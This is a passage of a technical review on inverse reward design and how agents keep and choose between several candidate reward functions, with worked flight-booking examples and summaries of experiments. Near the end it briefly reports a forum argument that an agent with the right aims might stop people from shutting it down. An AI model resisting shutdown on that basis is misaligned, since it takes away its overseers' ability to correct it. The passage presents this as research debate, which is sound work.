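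In the other two versions, the terrain type is hidden. Each cell gives the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and no feature stands for lava. The simulated designer wants +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. The designer turns these values into a reward in one of two ways:

- **Raw observations:** fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to the desired values, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells.
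- **Classifier features:** train a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and attach the desired values to the labels.

The paper plots the share of runs that entered lava but does not give the exact values. With known terrain, the robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both versions. The results with raw observations were similar, although neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many linear functions of the 50 numbers fit the three familiar terrains equally well but assign different rewards to lava, and worst-case planning avoids cells where the assigned rewards differ.

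All the methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier has to give every lava cell one of its three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as a target, which attracts a literal robot. The inference also becomes harder because the robot's pretended behaviour now comes from a reward that is not linear in the 50 numbers. The method has to find linear rewards that reproduce the behaviour and also work out how uncertain they are.

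These results support the basic idea, but the test is easy. The measure counts only lava, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score. The experiments also test the posterior and worst-case planning together, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the planning method after a preliminary comparison on the known-terrain versions. No person wrote any of the rewards. In the known-terrain versions, the experimenters drew the written reward at random, so they didn't test whether real designers behave as the observation model assumes.

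The paper acknowledges several limits. The rewards are linear in the features, and the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, for example, probably no linear reward would be close to the intended one. The simple model of designer error leaves out systematic mistakes, such as forgetting the same consideration in every project. Inference is also slow in complex environments because it requires solving many planning problems.

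Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. If the unfamiliar cells in the shortcut example were gold worth 5 each, the robot would score 14 points less by going round them than by crossing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important for this reason, and later work on active inverse reward design takes up that idea.

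### Combining rewards written for separate environments

A designer usually tests a reward in several environments. Adjusting it to fix one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. Each reward only has to work where the designer wrote it, and the system combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

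P(w | w′₁, …, w′ₙ) ∝ P(w)·P(w′₁ | w, M₁)· … ·P(w′ₙ | w, Mₙ)

The multiplication assumes that the designer writes each reward independently of the others, given the intended reward. Ratner and colleagues use the observation model of inverse reward design for each factor, with an agent that follows the best trajectory under the written reward.

Two short rewards can identify an intended reward that neither states. Suppose a developer intends R3 and chooses a reward for each of two routes. We model each choice as a noisily rational choice between that route's two flights, with β = 0.1.

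| Route | Flights | Written reward | Books | Probability under R1, R2, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100, 9 hours, on time; $140, 3 hours, on time | `-price` | $100 flight | 0.98, 0.12, 0.98 |
| 2 | $90, 3 hours, late; $120, 3 hours, on time | `-200*late` | $120 flight | 0.05, 0.05, 1.00 |

The first reward is evidence against R2, under which saving six hours is worth paying $40. The second is evidence against R1 and R2, under which saving $30 is worth arriving late. With priors of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the posterior is about 0.06 for R1, 0.01 for R2 and 0.93 for R3.

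If R3 were missing from the candidate set, R1 would have a probability of 0.88 given the same two rewards. R1 makes the developer's second reward very unlikely, but R2 fits the pair even worse. Dividing by the total keeps only their relative fit, so the 0.88 doesn't show that both fit badly. An agent that acted on R1 would book flight A, although the developer had written a reward specifically to penalise late arrivals. Written rewards that conflict can cause the same problem, because every candidate then makes at least one of them improbable.

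Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one joint reward for all of them. In one study, 30 people adjusted sliders to set the weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm, with weights on its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Every participant used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

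Part of that advantage could have come from treating written rewards as evidence, rather than from dividing up the work. Ratner and colleagues checked this by applying the same kind of inference to the joint rewards. This reduced the joint rewards' regret on the grid maps, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

They also varied the design problem, using grid maps with five terrain types. Averaged over these experiments, designing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than before. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types. With two types per map, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, every map required a complete reward. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

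People took longer to write rewards for maps on which few rewards produce the right behaviour. These maps are also more informative, because a reward that works there has few alternatives. Anyone choosing test environments therefore faces a trade-off, since the easiest ones to write rewards for rule out the fewest candidates.

The participants saw the route they had to reproduce, whereas real designers have to decide what good behaviour looks like. The system also planned with the average of the posterior, so these studies, like the FlightPref evaluation, don't test whether the posterior's spread was right.

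### When a language model writes the reward

Applying inverse reward design to generated code would require information that a human designer's situation normally supplies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known: the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have written, and how the agent behaves under each of them. The method also needs a prior over intended rewards and a value for β.

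The agent's behaviour may be the easiest part, because a search like Eureka's already trains an agent on each of its 80 programs, and the sampled approximation to Z(w) could reuse those agents' average feature totals. The set of possible rewards is harder to specify, because a language model can write almost any program. The LessWrong post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* covers robots that assume the wrong set of options. It leaves out cases where the person's choice falls outside the robot's set, on the grounds that the robot would detect this and fall back on a safe policy, but such cases could be common with generated code.

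More basically, the assumption about designers may not hold. Alice chose her reward because of how the robot behaved, or how she expected it to behave, on maps she knew. A language model that writes `return -price` from a sentence and a description of the software has never observed an agent act on the code. It may predict the resulting behaviour well, but somebody would have to test this before choosing β, for instance on tasks where the intended reward is known.

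The code cannot reveal more about this traveller than the sentence did, even with a perfect designer model, because the language model's only information about the traveller is the sentence. Suppose the system has already inferred probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the word "cheapest". If it then treats `return -price` as independent evidence from someone who tested the code on flights A, B and C, the probability of R1 rises to 0.99 because the system has counted the same word twice. The code could still improve a poor speaker model, since language models have learned a lot about how people use words, but it would only be another interpretation of the same sentence.

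The situation changes when a person watches the trained agent. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Text2Reward first revises its code until it runs, and users then watch the trained policy and comment on anything they dislike. If they keep the reward, they have accepted it after seeing its results in a particular environment. This is close to what inverse reward design assumes, with the user as the designer. In Eureka's loop, the designer is whoever wrote the metric F, so inverse reward design would apply more naturally to F itself, as a proxy that somebody wrote with certain test tasks in mind.

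Recent work has come close to this idea without computing a posterior over what the user wants. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls generated rewards "reward hypotheses", but the hypotheses are about which reward is most useful to train on at a given moment. The system copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on a common metric.

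On a simulated cabinet-opening task, these comparisons were unreliable while the agent was weak, but later ones could justify switching rewards during training. With hand-structured rewards, a short warm-up on a dense reward before switching to the task reward raised the average peak success rate from 0.215 to 0.389, and the final rate from 0.022 to 0.163, over eight random seeds. With generated rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates. Because the same metric defines success throughout, two rewards that agree on the training task but differ elsewhere would look equally good.

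*GRACE* (2025) could help with the restriction to linear rewards. It uses language models to infer reward programs from expert demonstrations, without a description of the task. In principle, a system could train an agent on the generated reward, treat the agent's behaviour as expert demonstrations, and have a language model write other programs that explain it. If the agent trained on `return -price` in an environment where every flight was on time, these programs could include one with a lateness penalty. But the programs wouldn't come with probabilities, and a language model that overlooked lateness when writing the original reward might overlook it again.

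## Generating the candidates and keeping the set complete

Bayes' rule compares candidate reward functions but doesn't generate them. R1, R2 and R3 came from thinking about what a traveller might mean by "cheapest". A booking agent needs its own source of candidates and a format for storing them, and both limit which goals it can consider.

### Six ways to store a set of candidates

| Form | What it can express | Main cost | How it fails |
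|---|---|---|---|
| List of programs | Any rule that code can compute | Generating each program, and often training an agent on it | Many near-copies that share an omission |
| Samples of weight vectors | Any trade-off between fixed features | Drawing samples and updating them after new evidence | No sample has a weight for an unlisted feature |
| Ensemble of neural networks | Rewards computed from raw images or text | Training and running every network | All the networks learn the same wrong feature |
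| List of goals in words | Anything a person can say | A language-model call per goal for every remark | Each sentence is underspecified too |
| Region of all rewards consistent with the data | Every weighting that fits, with no sampling | An optimisation problem for each new decision | One careless choice excludes the intended reward |
| Prediction set with a coverage guarantee | Outputs a model can generate, such as logical formulas | Calibration examples with known answers | The guarantee lapses when the instructions change |

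Programs can express rules that a linear reward cannot, such as "arrive before the meeting unless that costs over $500 more". Weight vectors are less flexible but easier to compare. Lin and colleagues could still list every combination of weights for their eight features, but two more features would bring the total to almost 10 million. When there are too many combinations to list, a system can instead sample perhaps 1,000 vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. This can miss improbable candidates. A group of rewards with a total probability of 0.1% will be absent from 1,000 independent samples about 37% of the time, which matters if a mistake under those rewards would be very serious.

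A region describes infinitely many rewards with a few inequalities. Suppose every candidate subtracts the price, h dollars per hour of travel, and L dollars for arriving late, and the traveller picks flight C from the original table. C beats B only if h is below about 8.33, and C beats A only if 5h + L is more than 25. These two conditions define a region that contains R3, where h = 0 and L = 200, but neither R1 nor R2. However, a region completely excludes every reward outside it. With β = 0.1, a traveller with R2 would pick C about 37% of the time, and one such choice would permanently remove R2, whereas a posterior would only make it less probable.

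Neural networks don't need a list of features, and developers often train several, hoping that their disagreements will reveal uncertainty. But *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that all the networks in such an ensemble have the same bias towards simple functions. If the cheapest flight was also the fastest on every past trip, and price is the easier feature to learn, all the networks may learn price and agree with each other.

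### When ten candidates count as one

Suppose a language model writes ten reward programs for the traveller's request. One is R1, one is R2, and the other eight are versions of R3 with lateness penalties between $100 and $500. On the original table, all eight versions book flight C, so for that decision the system has three candidates.

Counting them as ten also distorts the probabilities. If every program gets a prior of 0.1, R3, the reading that penalises lateness, starts at 0.8 only because the language model wrote it eight times. With the earlier probabilities of saying "cheapest" (0.80, 0.20 and 0.16), the posterior is 0.35 for R1, 0.09 for R2 and 0.56 for the versions of R3 together. If each reading starts with a prior of one third, the posterior is 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14, in the same order. The most probable reading changes from R3 to R1, although the traveller said the same thing in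 both cases. The repetitions would be informative only if the language model wrote each program about as often as travellers hold the corresponding reward.

Lee and colleagues give a definition for classifiers that carries over to rewards by analogy. They start with all the functions that fit the training data almost perfectly, and treat two of them as equivalent if they agree on every example in a chosen unlabelled set. For rewards, the unlabelled examples would be decisions the agent might face, and two rewards would be equivalent if they led to the same choice in each.

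Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends on the decisions they are used to make. Penalties of $200 and $500 are equivalent on the original table, but not once A and the $300 flight are the only options left. A system that merges candidates should keep the originals so it can separate them again.

Rewards that lead to the same best choice can also differ in how bad they make the alternatives. Lateness penalties of $30 and $500 both make C the best choice, but booking A has a regret of 5 under the first and 475 under the second. This difference can change which flight the system books if it weighs candidates against each other rather than following one at a time.

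### GOOD: goals as sentences

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, store the candidates as sentences and let the list change during a conversation. Their system, GOOD, works as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains only "Unspecified", which stands for a person without a stated goal.
2. Ask the user a question and record the reply.
3. For each goal, prompt a language model to role-play a person who wants it, and add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the reply. For "Unspecified", the prompt asks for a person but names no goal.
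4. If "Unspecified" scores highest, ask a language model to propose new goals based on the conversation.
5. Remove goals that a language model considers irrelevant or unsafe, and goals that have scored lowest for several rounds.
6. Score the revised list and choose actions that suit the most likely goals. If "Unspecified" still scores highest, do nothing yet.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the task is complete, for up to 20 rounds. Suppose the list contains "the lowest fare" and "the shortest journey", and the traveller says, "I can't walk in after they've started." People with either goal would rarely say this, so the words could be more probable from someone with no stated goal. If so, "Unspecified" ranks highest, and the language model might propose "arrive before the meeting starts".

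Ma and colleagues write the probability of a reply u given a goal g as

P(u | g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, ĝ)

where π(u, g) is the probability that the model gives to the reply when it role-plays goal g, and the sum runs over all the goals ĝ on the list. They call this a likelihood, but it is already a posterior. Say the model gives the traveller's reply a probability of 2 in a trillion under the lowest fare, 1 in a trillion under the shortest journey and 5 in a trillion under "Unspecified". The formula turns these into 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625, which add up to one across the goals. A likelihood would add up to one across all the replies that a person with a single goal could give. So π(u, g) is the likelihood, and the formula gives the posterior when all the goals have equal priors.

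The wrong label does no harm if the system uses the result in Bayes' rule, because the denominator is the same for every goal and cancels. But the published algorithm ranks the goals directly by these values, which assumes equal priors. As written, it also recomputes them each round, with the earlier conversation in the prompt but without the earlier probabilities. If the traveller's next reply is just "thanks", which is about equally likely whatever the goal, the probabilities become nearly equal again. Multiplying each round's values by the previous posterior would preserve the earlier evidence, but the system would have to score the old replies for every new goal it adds.

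Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step on its own with multiple-choice science questions. Each question had five answers, and a language model rephrased each answer in four ways to make a list of 20 "goals". The system received the original wording of the correct answer as the utterance and had to give the highest score to one of that answer's four rephrasings.

| Model | Without "Unspecified" | With "Unspecified" |
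|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Adding "Unspecified" reduces accuracy only slightly. The larger model does worse than the smaller one, which Ma and colleagues used from then on. They needed an open model because the method uses the probabilities of words that the model didn't generate. The test mainly measures whether the model can match a sentence to its paraphrase, which is much easier than working out what a person who says "cheapest" has left unsaid.

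In the full experiments, a language model played the users, following ten profiles for shopping, such as someone who wants a chocolate cake but can't eat gluten, and five for a simulated household robot. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with two reduced versions. One asked a language model to name the most likely goal without calculating scores, and GOOD did significantly better in both settings. The other kept no goals and chose its actions based on the whole dialogue. Human raters gave GOOD no significant advantage over that version in either setting. A language model that graded the results preferred GOOD for shopping but found no significant difference for the robot.

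The experiments used one run per profile and only 13 and 19 sets of human ratings, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The raters judged the final shopping basket or the robot's completed actions, and were told not to penalise inefficiency. A list of goals with probabilities might be most useful for deciding when to wait or ask, which these ratings hardly measure. Still, the results give no strong reason to maintain the list if a capable language model can act directly on the conversation.

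### Making the candidates disagree

GOOD proposes new goals only when the existing ones explain a reply badly. Another approach looks for different explanations from the start, even when one already fits. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose an AI system gets high rewards for videos of happy people and low rewards for videos of sad people. We might want it to make people happy, but "produce videos of happy people" also fits the data.

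Armstrong argues that the reward for producing videos will always fit best, because the training rewards were attached to videos. If a video shows an actor pretending to be happy, the video reward still predicts its score, but the reward for real happiness does not. A method that keeps only the best-fitting reward will therefore choose the wrong one. But Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world could explain the data far more easily by real human happiness than by, say, stock prices, though he tells AXRP that he hasn't proved this. If he is right, the intended reward should be among the first few alternatives, and a system that generates several candidates has a fair chance of including it.

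Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, forces a neural network to produce such alternatives. Their example is a classifier trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can get every training photo right by recognising either the animal or the background. DivDis gives one network several output layers, called heads, and trains them on a sum of three terms:

Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁·Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂·Σ L_balance(fᵢ)

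The label term makes every head fᵢ classify the training photos correctly. The term I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled photos from the new setting. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The balance term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled photo. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that the heads use different features. Suppose the unlabelled photos show a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. A head that recognises animals labels them cow, cow, camel, camel. A head that always gives the opposite label disagrees on all four photos, but it uses the same feature, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be. A head that recognises backgrounds labels the photos cow, camel, cow, camel. It agrees with the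 animal head on half of them, but knowing one head's label doesn't help predict the other's, so the mutual information is zero.

A person then labels a few photos on which the heads disagree, and the system keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested cases in which a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly throughout training. In these cases, DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

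The unlabelled examples determine which candidates DivDis can separate. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are always 0 or both are always 1, so a classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or just the upper left curve of either. Unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 can separate a classifier that uses the top digit from one that uses the bottom digit, but not from one that uses only the top digit's curve. For the booking agent, a similar method could separate R1 from R3 if the collection of fares included cheap flights that arrive late. If every flight in the collection arrived on time, the method would treat the two rewards as one candidate.

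In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to rewards. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end in the training levels, so "go right" and "get the coin" fit the rewards equally well. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position.

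Their own system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also recorded the first 50 steps of 50 new levels, without receiving any rewards. From these images and the training data it produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For a second version, a person compared an image that scored high under one candidate with an image that scored high under the other, and picked the one that showed the right goal. This version then trained on the chosen candidate for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

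| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one candidate | 71.70% |

The standard agent probably beats the simple rule because it avoids monsters and lava. In one level, it leaves the coin behind and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. Generating both candidates seems to have helped even before anyone chose between them.

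ACE is proprietary, its developers report the results, and the paper describes what ACE receives and produces but not how it constructs the two rewards. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it would have found the right pair if its developers had not known which pair to expect. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents had also seen some of the new levels, which could account for part of the gain. The paper doesn't compare them with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to say how close 71.70% is to the best possible result.

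### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction lets us state how often its set will contain the right answer, but it requires a collection of examples with known answers. It measures how badly a model scored the right answers on those examples, then sets a threshold that would have kept nearly all of those answers.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use it to translate instructions for robots into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula in this language is satisfied or not, so it is less expressive than a reward about trade-offs, but a set of formulas can represent several readings of an instruction. Their system builds each formula one piece at a time:

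1. At every step, it asks a language model for the next piece ten times and records how often each answer comes up, after merging synonyms.
2. For each calibration instruction, it finds the lowest frequency that the correct piece received at any step, from either of two language models. The instruction's error score is one minus that frequency.
3. It sorts the scores and uses one of the highest as a threshold. With 200 instructions and a target of 95%, this is the 191st smallest.
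4. For a new instruction, it keeps every answer whose frequency is at least one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, it keeps all the answers that came up at least three times in ten.

If exactly one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise it asks the second language model and keeps the answers that both sets contain. If several are left, the user chooses. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the finished formula is correct with at least the target probability if new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration instructions and the user always picks the right answer when it is available.

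For targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the success rates were 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24%. At the 99% target, the system needed the user's help with 4% of the instructions. Always taking the most frequent answer, without sets or help, succeeded 87.4% of the time. But when Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the old calibration and tested new kinds of tasks, such as relaying messages and answering questions, the success rates fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5%. Most of the errors occurred because the correct answer was missing from the sets.

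The guarantee also depends on what counts as correct. In one instruction, the robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may deliver the pass at any time, or only after it reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the first reading as correct and the second as an error, and they acknowledge that a user with a different interpretation could get worse results. If somebody labels every request for the "cheapest" flight as R1, a set can contain the labelled answer 99% of the time and never contain R3.

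Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, object that a planner executes one formula and can't use a set, though some planners do keep probabilities for several formulas. Their system either accepts a single translation or withholds it, and it limits the expected share of all instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. It scores a translation by turning the formula back into English and comparing it with the instruction, and by checking whether repeated translations agree. In one of the formal languages, GPT-5.2 made errors in 48% of its translations. With a limit of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the instructions. Since the limit is a share of all instructions, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong within that limit.

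Agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence of correctness, since 37.5% of the consistent translations were wrong. The benchmark also gives 114 instructions conflicting reference formulas, and no score based only on an instruction and its translation can show which formula the writer meant.

### When the intended reward is missing

The main objection to candidate sets is that they may omit the intended reward. For example, R1 reached a probability of 0.88 because R3 was missing.

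One way to account for missing rewards is to add a catch-all candidate that stands for every reward not on the list, as GOOD does with "Unspecified". A catch-all has no reward, so it can't be used to choose a flight, but it can trigger a search for new candidates. To compare it with the other candidates, we need a probability for each piece of evidence under the catch-all. GOOD gets this from a role-play without a goal, which roughly represents an average person.

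GOOD's trigger works for remarks that none of the listed goals explains, but not for remarks that fit a listed goal well, as underspecified requests often do. With the earlier numbers, 80% of travellers with R1 would say "cheapest", compared with 40% of all travellers. If the list contains only R1 and the catch-all, R1 explains the remark much better, so the system never searches for R2 or R3.

A system can also check how well its whole list predicts the evidence, not just which candidate does best. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the evidence under the list. In the example with the two written rewards, this is about 26% if the list includes R3 and 2.6% if it doesn't. Choosing at random between the two flights on each route would produce the same pair of bookings 25% of the time, so a list that gives them about a tenth of that probability is probably missing something.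 The system needs a baseline like this because any particular sentence or long series of choices has a low probability anyway.

Letting the system learn how reliably people choose can hide a missing candidate. Suppose R1 is the only candidate, and a traveller books C rather than A ten times in a row. The best-fitting β is zero, which means the traveller picks at random. But someone picking at random would choose C all ten times only about once in a thousand. When the system treats a consistent pattern of choices as random, that is a sign that a candidate is missing.

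Both checks need evidence that conflicts with the list. If every flight so far has arrived on time, R1 explains the traveller's bookings as well as R3 does, and neither check finds a problem until the first cheap flight with a late arrival. Checking for unfamiliar inputs can help. Wang and colleagues reject instructions that differ too much from a reference collection before translating them. They tested this filter by switching to simpler or more complex instructions without recalibrating. It reduced the rate of accepted errors in five of six cases, in one from 12.3% to 7.6%. In the sixth, the rate stayed at 15.1%, above the 10% limit. Such a filter would accept "Book me the cheapest flight to the meeting" because its wording is ordinary, even if the traveller's intention is unusual. A booking agent would need to apply the filter to the flights as well.

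Another reply is to start with a wide prior, which gives some probability to many considerations that nobody has mentioned. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 considerations that may or may not matter give over a million combinations before the system considers any weights. The choice of prior also affects decisions. If the weight on lateness is equally likely to be anything from −500 to +500, the average is zero, and an agent that maximises expected reward ignores lateness, just as the robot that averaged over lava weights took the shortcut. If the penalty is equally likely to be anything from zero to $500, the average is $250, and the agent books C instead of A. If the range extends to $1 million, the same agent would pay almost half a million dollars to arrive on time.

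A useful prior must therefore include some knowledge of what people normally want, and Armstrong has proposed language models as a source. He argues that an observer can't infer the goals of someone who may be irrational from behaviour alone. A traveller who books flight A could care only about the price, or could want to be on time and have misread the timetable. To decide between these explanations, the observer needs what Armstrong calls normative assumptions, about what people value and which of their actions are mistakes. Language models have learned many such assumptions from human writing. When Armstrong asked GPT-3 about a weak chess move by Garry Kasparov, GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov wanted to win if the opponent was a computer and the prize was $700,000, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter if she was the opponent.

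For the flight request, a language model could list considerations that the traveller left out, such as lateness, luggage and the journey from the airport, and indicate whether people usually seek or avoid each one. It could also suggest plausible sizes for the penalties. Armstrong notes that this knowledge is about descriptions, so a system still has to connect the words to what they describe. This is easy for "late", which the system can check against a timetable, and much harder for "human flourishing".

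## Choosing an action when the candidates disagree

After hearing "cheapest", the booking agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to R1, 0.2 to R2 and 0.1 to R3. Each candidate ranks a different flight first, but the agent can book only one. It needs a decision rule, which turns the scores and probabilities into a choice. In the formulas below, Rᵢ(a) is the score of flight a under candidate Rᵢ.

| Rule | Choose the flight a with | A | B | C | Choice |
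|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable candidate | the highest score under the Rᵢ with the largest P(Rᵢ) | **−90** | −140 | −115 | A |
| Expected reward | the highest Σ P(Rᵢ)·Rᵢ(a) | −132 | −146 | **−127** | C |
| Worst case | the highest minᵢ Rᵢ(a) | −290 | **−170** | −175 | B |
| Minimax regret | the lowest maxᵢ [max_b Rᵢ(b) − Rᵢ(a)] | 175 | 50 | **25** | C |

An agent that follows the most probable candidate ignores a 30% chance that A is the wrong flight. Maximizing expected reward takes that chance into account and favours C, but by only $5 over A. If the agent had assumed that the traveller could see the flights and was partly referring to one of them, its probabilities for the candidates would have been 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, and A would have won by $7.

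The worst-case rule and minimax regret use only the list of candidates, not their probabilities. B and C both score lowest under R2, where B is $5 better, so the worst-case rule picks B. It does this even though C is $25 better under both R1 and R3. Minimax regret picks C because C is never more than $25 worse than the best flight.

### Putting the candidates on a common scale

All three candidates subtract one point per dollar, so a dollar counts equally whichever candidate is right. Another convention is to rescale each candidate so that its best flight scores 10 and its worst scores 0.

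| Flight | R1 | R2 | R3 | Expected reward | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 8.3 | 10 | 6.2 | **5** | **5** |

Maximizing expected reward now leads to A, and the worst-case rule leads to C. Each candidate still ranks the flights in the same order, with the same relative gaps between them. The rescaling only changed how much a point under one candidate counts relative to a point under another. In dollars, C scores 175 higher than A under R3, and A scores 25 higher than C under R1, a ratio of seven to one that rescaling reduces to two to one.

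A comment under Armstrong's post *When Goodharting is optimal* shows that, for expected reward, multiplying each candidate Rᵢ by a factor Sᵢ has the same effect as replacing its probability with one proportional to P(Rᵢ)·Sᵢ. A designer who rescales the candidates for convenience therefore changes the agent's effective beliefs. Rescaling the flight scores, for example, is equivalent to keeping them in dollars and changing the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03.

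Evidence about the traveller may not settle which scale is right. Under noisily rational choice, multiplying a reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A traveller also holds only one of these rewards, so none of their choices compares a point under R1 with a point under R3. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a paper on training agents that divide their belief between ethical theories, lists the same difficulty of reaching a principled trade-off between "competing but incomparable reward functions" as a technical complication.

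Flights are an easier case because a price term lets rewards be converted into dollars, although a dollar might matter less to a traveller whose employer pays. A candidate that counted only hours would have no price term, so it couldn't be converted. Rescaling by the best and worst options is always possible, but the result depends on which options are available. Suppose a fourth flight appears that takes three hours, arrives on time and costs $640. No candidate ranks it above B or C, but it widens every candidate's range. The rescaled expected rewards of A and C become 9.55 and 9.66, so adding a flight that nobody would book makes the agent switch from A to C. Dollars therefore seem the better scale here.

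Armstrong argues that an agent with many candidate reward functions needs to normalise them somehow. A few candidates will happen to give very high scores for little effort, and an agent that maximises expected reward will pursue those unless they are very improbable. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. He believes that normalisation removes the problem, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

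### Why averaging turns the set back into one reward

Maximising expected reward over a candidate set is the same as maximising a single reward. For any policy π,

Σ P(Rᵢ)·E[Rᵢ | π] = E[Σ P(Rᵢ)·Rᵢ | π]

The sum on the right is one reward function, the average of the candidates. For the flights, its weights are the means −1, −2 and −20, which give A a score of −90 − 22 − 20 = −132, as in the table. An agent given only this reward, without R1, R2 and R3, would make the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in the appendix to "Inverse Reward Design", where they explain why they inferred a whole distribution but didn't plan with its average.

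The set can still change the decision if the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, expects to learn more about the reward before it has to act, or treats some candidates as constraints. As a constraint, for example, it could refuse any flight with a regret above $100 under any candidate that has a probability of at least 5%, which rules out A.

The agent with an off switch waited because it expected to learn something from the traveller's decision. In the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), the user michaelcohen argues that people who expect uncertain agents to be careful are thinking of agents that expect to learn. An agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs acts on the average, however uncertain it is.

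Rohin Shah, replying to the post, thinks this would be acceptable if the candidates included the right reward and the agent interpreted the evidence correctly. The agent would then have the right aims, even if it stopped people from shutting it down. He objects that both conditions are hard to guarantee.

Averaging can also look reckless when the candidates conflict. Armstrong describes a robot in a short corridor, where one candidate rewards every turn spent in the left-hand square and the other rewards every turn spent in the right-hand square. If the first candidate is slightly more probable, the robot goes left and stays there forever. This seems unfair to someone who holds the right-hand reward, but Armstrong argues that they should accept the rule in advance, as long as either reward was equally likely to turn out more probable. Moving back and forth between the squares would waste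 turns in the middle.

Armstrong stresses that the proviso is the weak point. Inference methods often assign higher probability to simpler rewards, and the intended reward is usually more complicated than the other candidates, so the system may systematically give it too little probability. In that case, the less probable candidates should have more influence than their probabilities suggest, which is an argument for a cautious rule.

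### Worst cases need a reference point

In a task with many steps, "the worst case" could mean two different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe both, for a list of sampled weights wᵢ:

- **Per trajectory:** choose the trajectory ξ with the highest minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ). One candidate has to account for the whole course of events.
- **Per step:** choose the trajectory with the highest Σ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s), summed over its states s. The worst candidate can be a different one at every step.

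Suppose a return trip leaves at dawn and comes back after midnight. One candidate penalises early starts and scores the two legs −50 and −10. The other penalises late returns and scores them −10 and −50. A second trip avoids the early start and the late return but costs more, and it scores −40 per leg under both candidates. If the worst case is taken over the whole trajectory, the dawn trip scores −60 and beats the second trip's −80. If the worst case is taken separately at each step, the dawn trip scores −50 − 50 = −100 and loses, although neither candidate scores both legs −50.

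The per-step rule is therefore more pessimistic than any candidate on the list. But it did substantially better than the per-trajectory rule in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava experiments, and they suspect that their approximate inference was the reason. The per-step rule works if each terrain type gets a bad score from at least one sample, whereas the per-trajectory rule needs a single sample that gives them all bad scores, which a limited collection may not contain. The per-trajectory rule is also harder to plan with, because its score may not break down into a reward for each state.

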